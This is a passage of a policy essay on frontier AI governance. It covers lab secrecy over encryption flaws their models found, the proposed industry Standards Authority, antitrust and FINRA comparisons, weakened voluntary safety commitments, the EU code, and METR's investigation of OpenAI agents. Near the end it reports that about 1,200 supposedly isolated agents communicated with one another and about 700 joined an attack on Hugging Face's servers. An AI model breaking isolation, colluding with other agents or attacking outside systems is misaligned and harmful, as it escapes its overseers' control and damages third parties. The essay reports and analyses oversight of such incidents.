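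| Affected algorithms | Withheld them | Yes, by narrowing the search | To decide which systems to replace first |
| Existence of the weaknesses | Announced it | Slightly, by showing that a search can succeed | To start replacing old encryption |
| Exact dates of discovery | Withheld them | Perhaps a little, for a time | To judge whether the labs warned officials promptly |
| Reasons for what they disclosed | Gave them only in general terms | Mostly not | To judge whether the secrecy was justified |

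The case for hiding the attack method is strong. Most users don't need it to protect themselves, because the remedy is the same whatever the attack, but a criminal or hostile government could use it immediately. Whether to name the algorithms is less clear. Naming them would help attackers decide where to look, but keeping the names secret leaves some people unsure whether they are affected. For example, Bitcoin's signatures depend on one kind of mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement left open whether that kind was affected.

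Secrecy also made the official warnings hard to interpret. On 2 December, three federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders had no evidence to judge whether they were.

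Telling the government first also carries a risk. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had warned at the June hearing that governments sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret to use them for surveillance. His example was EternalBlue, a flaw that the NSA discovered and that criminals and foreign governments later exploited. The labs reduced this risk by announcing that the new weaknesses exist, because people can now replace their encryption without waiting for officials to say more.

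The method may not stay secret for as long as the labs would like. They acknowledge in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two companies had already found weaknesses separately. The companies have not disclosed whether these were the same weaknesses, but if two labs could find weaknesses within months of each other, a third may soon do so too. Secrecy then gives defenders an unknown amount of time to prepare, which they can use only if they know they need to hurry.

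The labs could still disclose how they reached their decision. Publishing the date each lab told the government, and what officials asked them to leave out, would help readers judge the claim that both had reported the weaknesses "promptly". If the dates would help a competitor estimate how quickly a new model can find such flaws, the labs could release them once most of the important systems have moved to the new standards. Both labs belong to the Forum, and its agreement covers capabilities related to cyberattacks, but the statement does not mention whether they warned the other four members.

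A safety committee could apply the same reasoning when it blocks a model because the model can break encryption. It would keep the attack secret but publish its decision, the rule it applied and how members voted. Sometimes announcing the decision would reveal too much. If officials suddenly banned a single algorithm, for example, attackers would know to look for a weakness in it. The committee would then have a reason to delay the announcement until users have had time to switch, but not to keep the decision secret after that.

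## The labs' plan for their own standards authority

In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind called for an American AI standards body under federal supervision. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to start one without federal supervision, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies have drafted the plan in private, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke anonymously.

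### From an essay to a working group

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published his proposal for a standards body on 14 July, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American brokers. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. Independent members would hold most seats on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. The rules would cover every frontier model, wherever it was built and whether or not the public could download it.

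According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a tougher approach, in which a federal agency would have the power from its first day to block a release.

The White House seemed interested at first. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for such a body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese newswire report, says officials drafted an executive order but had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer because it lacked support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, instead blames opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.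 Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Both explanations rest on unnamed sources, and both could be right, since objections from two such powerful executives might well be why the order lacked support.

According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that is true, officials let three of the firms that the rules are meant to restrain write the first draft. Nobody has published the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether it came with conditions, such as consulting smaller developers.

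Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting regularly since July. The talks became public on 13 September, when The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had begun before Amodei's public appeal on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

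OpenAI confirmed little more than that the talks were happening. The name, the timetable and the decision to go ahead without government oversight come from anonymous sources in a second report by The Information, on 24 September. The companies do not seem to have announced a charter, chief executive or list of members by early December 2026, although their reported target of the end of the year or early 2027 had not yet passed.

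The reported plan therefore has less government involvement than either Hassabis or Amodei had publicly asked for. They may have accepted it as a temporary step after the order stalled, or their companies may have found they preferred it. Minutes of the working group would help show which explanation is right.

### What the authority would do, and who is designing it

李 gives the fullest account of the planned remit. The authority would:

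- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily;
- certify auditing firms and individual auditors.

The authority would also set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models. The working group had not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members thought it lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests of their own. The division of labour between the authority and CAISI was still undecided, as were the terms of membership.

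Enforcement is the largest gap. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) notes that nobody has set out what powers the authority would have. If a lab released a model that had failed a test, the authority might fine or expel the lab, publish the result, or do nothing. Fines and expulsion would depend on a contract that the labs had signed. The authority could publish the result only if its rules allowed it, and doing so would affect the lab only through its reputation.

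No report names the three companies' representatives. The leaked names are those of candidates for jobs at the authority. They include Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. 财联社 reports that it had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

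The group did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, to be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the rules later if their models reached the threshold. Hassabis's original plan would have applied the same tests to open and closed frontier models from the start.

A developer left out of the first assessments saves money and time, at least for a while, and its rivals might complain that it has an unfair advantage. But if it has no say in drafting the standards, it may later have to pass tests that its competitors designed around their own products. For example, an incident-reporting rule might assume that a developer can watch how customers use its model and withdraw the model after an accident. The three founders could easily comply because they run their models on their own computers, but an open-weight developer could not,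 because it can do neither once people have downloaded its model.

### What makes FINRA's rules binding

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It licenses brokers, writes and enforces rules for them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

FINRA's authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to let associations of brokers regulate their own members. Such an association must register with the SEC, and nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must belong to one. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. Since FINRA is the only general association of this kind, a broker it expels usually can't keep trading securities with the public.

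The Act also controls how FINRA makes rules. A typical change goes through three steps:

1. FINRA files the proposed text with the SEC and explains its purpose and its likely effect on competition.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anyone may comment.
3. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with the Act, and otherwise rejects it.

The Act bars rules that discriminate unfairly between brokers or burden competition more than the Act's purposes require. A small firm that thinks its larger rivals have written a rule against it can therefore object before the rule takes effect, and a public agency has to consider the objection. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules, and members can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to the courts.

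FINRA's board still deliberates in private, but outsiders see its drafts before they are final. The arrangement otherwise resembles the APSA task force's compromise, in which a body publishes its reasons but not its proceedings.

| | FINRA | The labs' authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute and registration with the SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Terms undecided |
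| Supervisor | The SEC, which approves and can amend the rules | None |
| Draft rules | Published for comment | No procedure reported |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Hassabis proposed an independent majority; the group's choice is unknown |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with a right of appeal | Not set out |

The proposed authority would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by industry, so calling it a "FINRA for AI" is misleading as long as it has no statute and no supervisor. It would be closer to a trade association that writes technical standards.

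FINRA's legal framework doesn't guarantee tough enforcement either. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thought its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, though it advises on securities lawsuits and so has some interest in finding bad brokers. Even so, these are failures to use powers that FINRA already had, and publishing draft rules for comment does nothing to prevent them.

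### When rivals may set standards together

Antitrust law gives the three labs a reason to prefer a standards body to a simple agreement among themselves. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, explained why in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem. He thinks courts are unlikely to accept a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, meaning one that is not part of any wider cooperation, though he allows that a grave enough threat might change their minds. He expects that competitors who set the pace of innovation together would choose the most profitable pace, and that it would be much slower than the best one for society.

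He considers a properly constructed standards organisation more promising. About 600 private ones operate in the United States, and courts now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason, so a challenger has to prove that the organisation has market power and that the standard limits competition on price or quality. Market power is usually easy to prove when an organisation covers a whole industry, so most of the argument is about the standard and how the members adopted it.

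In the leading case, *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators sued after the National Sanitation Foundation refused to approve its design, and lost. The court held that a challenger must show either that the organisation had discriminated against it compared with its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Hovenkamp points out that the foundation's standards gave manufacturers reasonable, objective requirements before they put a product on the market. He adds that members of a standards organisation may agree not to deploy a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe. By that reasoning, the labs could lawfully promise to hold back any model that failed a reasonable test, even though a promise simply to slow down would probably be illegal.

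He also describes two cases in which members went too far. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit organised a vote inside the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic conduit out of its model building code, regardless of the product's merits. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Hydrolevel*, people connected with one manufacturer used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's safety device for boilers. An executive of that manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned an inquiry to the society, and the chairman then drafted the society's reply.

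Openness would have helped in only one of these cases. If the engineering society had circulated the reply before sending it, the rival could have corrected it. But the vote against plastic conduit took place at a large meeting open to anyone who joined the association, and the steel companies won by paying for more people to come. The fire association needed a limit on how many votes one interest could control, and the labs' authority, with three founding companies, would need one even more.

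Hovenkamp's test does not require open meetings, but it makes published criteria valuable, because a developer can hardly prove discrimination without knowing what its competitors had to pass. Federal law requires more of organisations that want extra protection. A 2004 act guarantees standards organisations the rule of reason and spares them triple damages if they notify the antitrust agencies of their work. It applies only to organisations whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The agencies publish these notices, whereas the Schiff–Banks bill on threat-sharing would keep its notices secret. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages.

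The White House's reported advice would not protect the labs either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that an agreement between competitors does not become legal just because officials know about it and quietly approve.

### Would the rules keep smaller developers out?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but, according to The Straits Times, objects to who would write them, to the exclusion of other companies, and to the interests he thinks the rules would serve.

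Fixed compliance costs could burden small labs more than large ones. Suppose that testing, audits and incident reporting cost every developer 20 million dollars a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a lab that earns 20 billion dollars and 10 percent for one that earns 200 million. Analysts cited by 财联社 expect such costs to become another barrier for small labs, which already struggle to afford computing power. If this happened without the founders intending it, it would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

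Cost does not explain all of the opposition. Meta can afford any plausible audit, so Zuckerberg's objection must have another basis, perhaps a dislike of new regulation or the difficulty of applying the tests to downloadable models. If the threshold exempts weaker models, small developers would pay nothing until they built something dangerous enough to test. The charge of capture is therefore most serious for a company about to reach the frontier, because it would have to pay the full cost just as it began to compete with the founders.

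Defenders of the plan can reply that somebody had to start. The executive order had failed, Congress was moving slowly, and the labs know more than anyone else about how their models behave. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy agree that the expertise needed to test frontier models is increasingly concentrated in private companies.

The reply is more convincing about willingness than about knowledge. Evaluators outside the labs have tested frontier models for years, and the working group's own list of scientific advisers includes the founder of METR. The three firms were not quite alone in their willingness, either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal in July, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to Kahn, but no report places Microsoft or Musk's company in the working group. OpenAI was also backing a separate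 standards effort called Appia, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as developing open specifications for assessing AI systems. The need to start quickly may explain why three firms met in July, but it is a poor reason to keep others out of the drafting until the launch, especially since banks with early access shaped the Basel II text in ways that latecomers could not undo.

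Nguyen and colleagues conclude that industry can supply most of the money and staff for a new body, but not a neutral convener. They propose that a small coalition, including a civil-society group and a research institution that the defence establishment trusts, work on the design with the labs and the government. Somebody would still have to choose the coalition, and no public body had offered to do so after the order stalled.

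### What to look for in the rules

Until the authority publishes a rule, neither side can prove much. These provisions would be the most informative:

| Provision | Would support the charge of capture | Would support the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for testing | Turns on features that the founders' rivals share, such as downloadable weights | Turns on dangerous abilities, measured by published benchmarks |
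| Costs | The same fee for every developer | Fees that rise with revenue, and shared testing tools |
| Standards | The founders pay for them and can veto changes | Neutral money pays for them, and outsiders can comment on drafts |
| Auditors | The founders decide who qualifies | Any auditor who meets published criteria qualifies |
| Access to models | Each lab decides release by release | Labs commit for several years and can't quietly withdraw |
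| A failed test | No consequence, or a private warning | A delayed release, even for a founder |

Several of the provisions in the right-hand column come from Nguyen and colleagues. They don't want AI companies' money to influence the standards, and would have the companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. They don't identify a donor large enough to replace the companies, and Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry because large-scale testing needs so much computing power. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal on access is easier to adopt. A lab would promise money and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not withdraw one after an embarrassing result and still claim credit for the other.

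The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants a clear route from voluntary to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies comply. A fixed date for making the rules compulsory would be persuasive evidence in the founders' favour, because they would be committing themselves before they knew which of their models might fail. If the authority has to wait until the labs agree that its tests are "effective", the labs can postpone compulsory rules indefinitely.

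The provision on failed tests may reveal the most, because a rule that the founders already satisfy doesn't require them to change anything. Outsiders could check how the authority applied this provision if it adopted the three levels of disclosure that Nguyen and colleagues propose: public ratings, detailed findings for the lab alone, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A smaller developer could then see whether a founder had sold a model despite its poor rating, without anyone publishing a method of attack.

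## Commitments made in public and who can check them

Frontier labs have also made safety promises in public, some to governments and some in policies on their own websites. Outsiders know what each lab promised and can look for evidence that it kept its word. If publicity is enough to make a commitment binding, the labs should have kept these promises.

### What the labs promised in 2023 and 2024

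In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments had no deadlines, and no one had the job of checking them.

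In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. The list of companies on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later grew to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below its own limits, according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

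The frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept their promises. By late 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

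Anyone could see which companies had missed the deadline, but this did little to speed them up. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu (by then renamed Z.ai) to publish full frameworks.

### How researchers scored the promises

Most of the promises were about conduct, which is harder to check than whether a company has published a document. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect spies and thieves among its staff. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen signatories on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

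In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were based on what the companies had written, so a company could score well without following its framework, or score badly despite taking precautions it had not written down.

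The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave seven experts a file of evidence on each of nine companies. The experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute published the averages. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

| Study | What it scored | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average, 53% | Apple, 13% |
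| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median, 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, on 37 indicators | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D− | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored the same as one that broke it. The scores therefore don't directly measure how often companies kept their word. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which can't be right because no company met all three security indicators, so the five that scored above zero could bring the average to 21 percent at most.) A lab has good reason not to publish how it detects attempts to steal its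 weights. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had disclosed something, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

The study also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. The Forum's private meetings may help labs keep their promises, but all six members were also among the seven companies that signed first, so the study can't separate the effect of the Forum from whatever made those companies sign early. It also counted Forum membership as evidence of sharing information, but this explains only a few points of the gap.

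Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. They therefore calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Their more damaging finding is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. A reader of such a framework can't tell whether the company has broken it.

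The Future of Life Institute's index covers the most evidence, but it depends most on the graders' judgement. The institute is also not a neutral party. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. These can't explain the low grades across the industry, though. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's is the clearest case because both versions of its promise are public.

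### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's explanation at the time that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In the version in force from May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" and ruled out training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

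*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, traces the history of an exception to Anthropic's requirements that appeared in a footnote. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its requirements if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

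Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The stronger measures needed for more capable models are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving only models that can dramatically speed up AI research.

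The table shows what each version promised if Anthropic did not have adequate safeguards for such a model.

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Hold the model back | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Hold the model back | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
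| A close rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Hold the model back | No promise to delay |

The last row may matter most in practice. Both of the remaining promises require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack this evidence. Labs keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so one lab's secrecy can release another from a public promise. A trusted body with access to several labs could supply that evidence without publishing it, but the policy doesn't provide for one.

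### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic (2026) gave a collective action problem as its main reason for the change. If one careful lab stops while the others continue, the least careful labs set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that the US government had become less interested in regulation, and that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for any company acting alone.

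The developer had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, though this did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

Williams and Freund also describe an argument that the old policy discouraged candour. A lab that declared its model dangerous would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so it had a reason not to declare it. A strict public promise can therefore make a lab less honest about whether the promise applies, much as a committee member may stay quiet about a doubt that would cost her employer money. The new policy is meant to reduce this pressure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months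 that gives its view of the overall danger, and it can admit that the danger is high without having to stop.

An admission is less informative when a lab gives up less to make it. If a lab stopped work on a valuable model, governments and rivals would have to take notice, because no company does that lightly. Williams and Freund doubt that a report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable but defended releasing the model.

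Critics also objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund reply that the footnote had always made the promise conditional, but they concede that many people had read it as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They disliked the change at first but came to think it was better to withdraw the promise honestly than to leave in place one that the company would not have kept.

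Their defence is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused, as they suspected. Nobody knows whether it would have, because Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and releasing a model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is similarly meant to bind a lab when competition gets harder, and it loses much of its purpose if the lab can withdraw it then.

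### What publicity achieved

Outsiders could see exactly what Anthropic had given up, because they had the old text, the new text and a list of changes. They had no comparable record when the White House asked labs to withhold models from Britain's AISI, because the terms of AISI's access had never been public. Anthropic also looked like an opportunist to many people, as Elster would have expected, but the company had decided that keeping the promise would be worse than losing trust.

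Publicity also gave outsiders no say in the decision. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the public interest. These people could have refused the changes, and they deliberated in private. The public can read their reasons but has no record of any doubts or votes.

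Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* restored a little of what critics had found missing. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to, though it could hardly break a commitment only to consider something. It also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Criticism may have prompted these changes, but Anthropic described the wording on pauses as mostly a clarification.

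Reputation is also a weaker restraint when competitors weaken their commitments too. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. A customer who wanted to punish Anthropic would have had trouble finding a frontier lab with a firmer promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a lasting replacement.

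California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to a million dollars for each violation of it, as Stelling and colleagues explain. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines also gives labs a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a document separate from its voluntary policy, so the law may not cover the promises in that policy.

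### A code drafted in the open, with reports that stay closed

The European Union tried to combine an open drafting process with legal force. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office began drafting the code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts for comment before the final text appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

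The Commission also invited the companies that would have to follow the code to separate workshops with the chairs during each round of drafting, saying they were its main addressees. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave large AI companies privileged access. By their account, most other participants could do little in the large online meetings beyond submitting questions and voting on other people's.

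Community banks made a stronger version of this complaint about Basel II. In Brussels, outsiders could read each draft and comment on it within weeks, so a company that won a concession in a workshop had to expect someone to notice. But the public saw no further drafts between March 2025 and the final version four months later. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained that late changes had weakened the code's provisions on public transparency. If they were right, publishing the earlier drafts was not enough to protect those provisions.

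A company that signs the safety chapter of the final code must give the regulator, the AI Office, its framework and a report on each of its riskiest models. It must publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public can therefore read the rules but usually not the reports that show whether a company followed them.

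If a company's reports reveal a breach, the Act still lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of 20 billion dollars, 3 percent would be 600 million, compared with California's maximum of one million per violation. The Commission was due to gain this power in August 2026. Europeans have to trust the AI Office to use it, because without published reports they can't tell whether a lack of fines means that companies are complying or that the regulator is lenient.

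### A call without deadlines and an agreement without a text

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

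The Paris Call is as public as the Seoul commitments, but it will be harder to check. The Midas Project could report on Seoul within days of the deadline because every signatory owed a document by then. The Paris Call has no comparable deadline, and a company that refuses an outside test can say that testing was not appropriate in that case.

The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In its account, China said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

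An unwritten agreement may be easier to reach, since neither leader has to defend its exact words at home. But two governments that remember it differently can both believe they are keeping it. Suppose a commander approves a list of targets in the morning and an AI system chooses when to strike them in the afternoon. One side could say that a human was involved and the other could deny it, with no text to settle the matter. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

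Outsiders could not have verified the agreement even if it had been written down, because armed forces keep their procedures secret. A written version would only have shown what each side had accepted, so that a later official or a foreign ally could quote it. How much this would help depends on whether either government minds being quoted.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Published promises are of limited use if only the lab knows what happened. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test, OpenAI invited the nonprofit METR to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

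Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators did not examine a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

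METR states at the top of the report that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing material hear from someone who has seen it whether it matters. AISI's public terms contain no such assurance. Anthropic's policy gives its outside reviewers a similar task, but requires a review only when a report on a very capable model leaves out important information or when the trust asks for one.

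METR acknowledges that its own incentives "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its main conclusions. It needs good relations with the labs, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. Critics of AISI could only infer this kind of pressure from which models AISI named. METR's admission is direct evidence that the pressure exists, even in an organisation that takes no fee.

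METR kept its access after pointing out gaps in OpenAI's data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited METR back and provided more data twice, first when METR questioned how the company had put the data together and later when METR noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny that summer, so a lab that had kept an incident quiet might have been less generous.

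A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. METR also wants more than it got in August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks investigators should also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

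### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside investigator also depends on employees who are willing to explain what the files mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides disagree about why.

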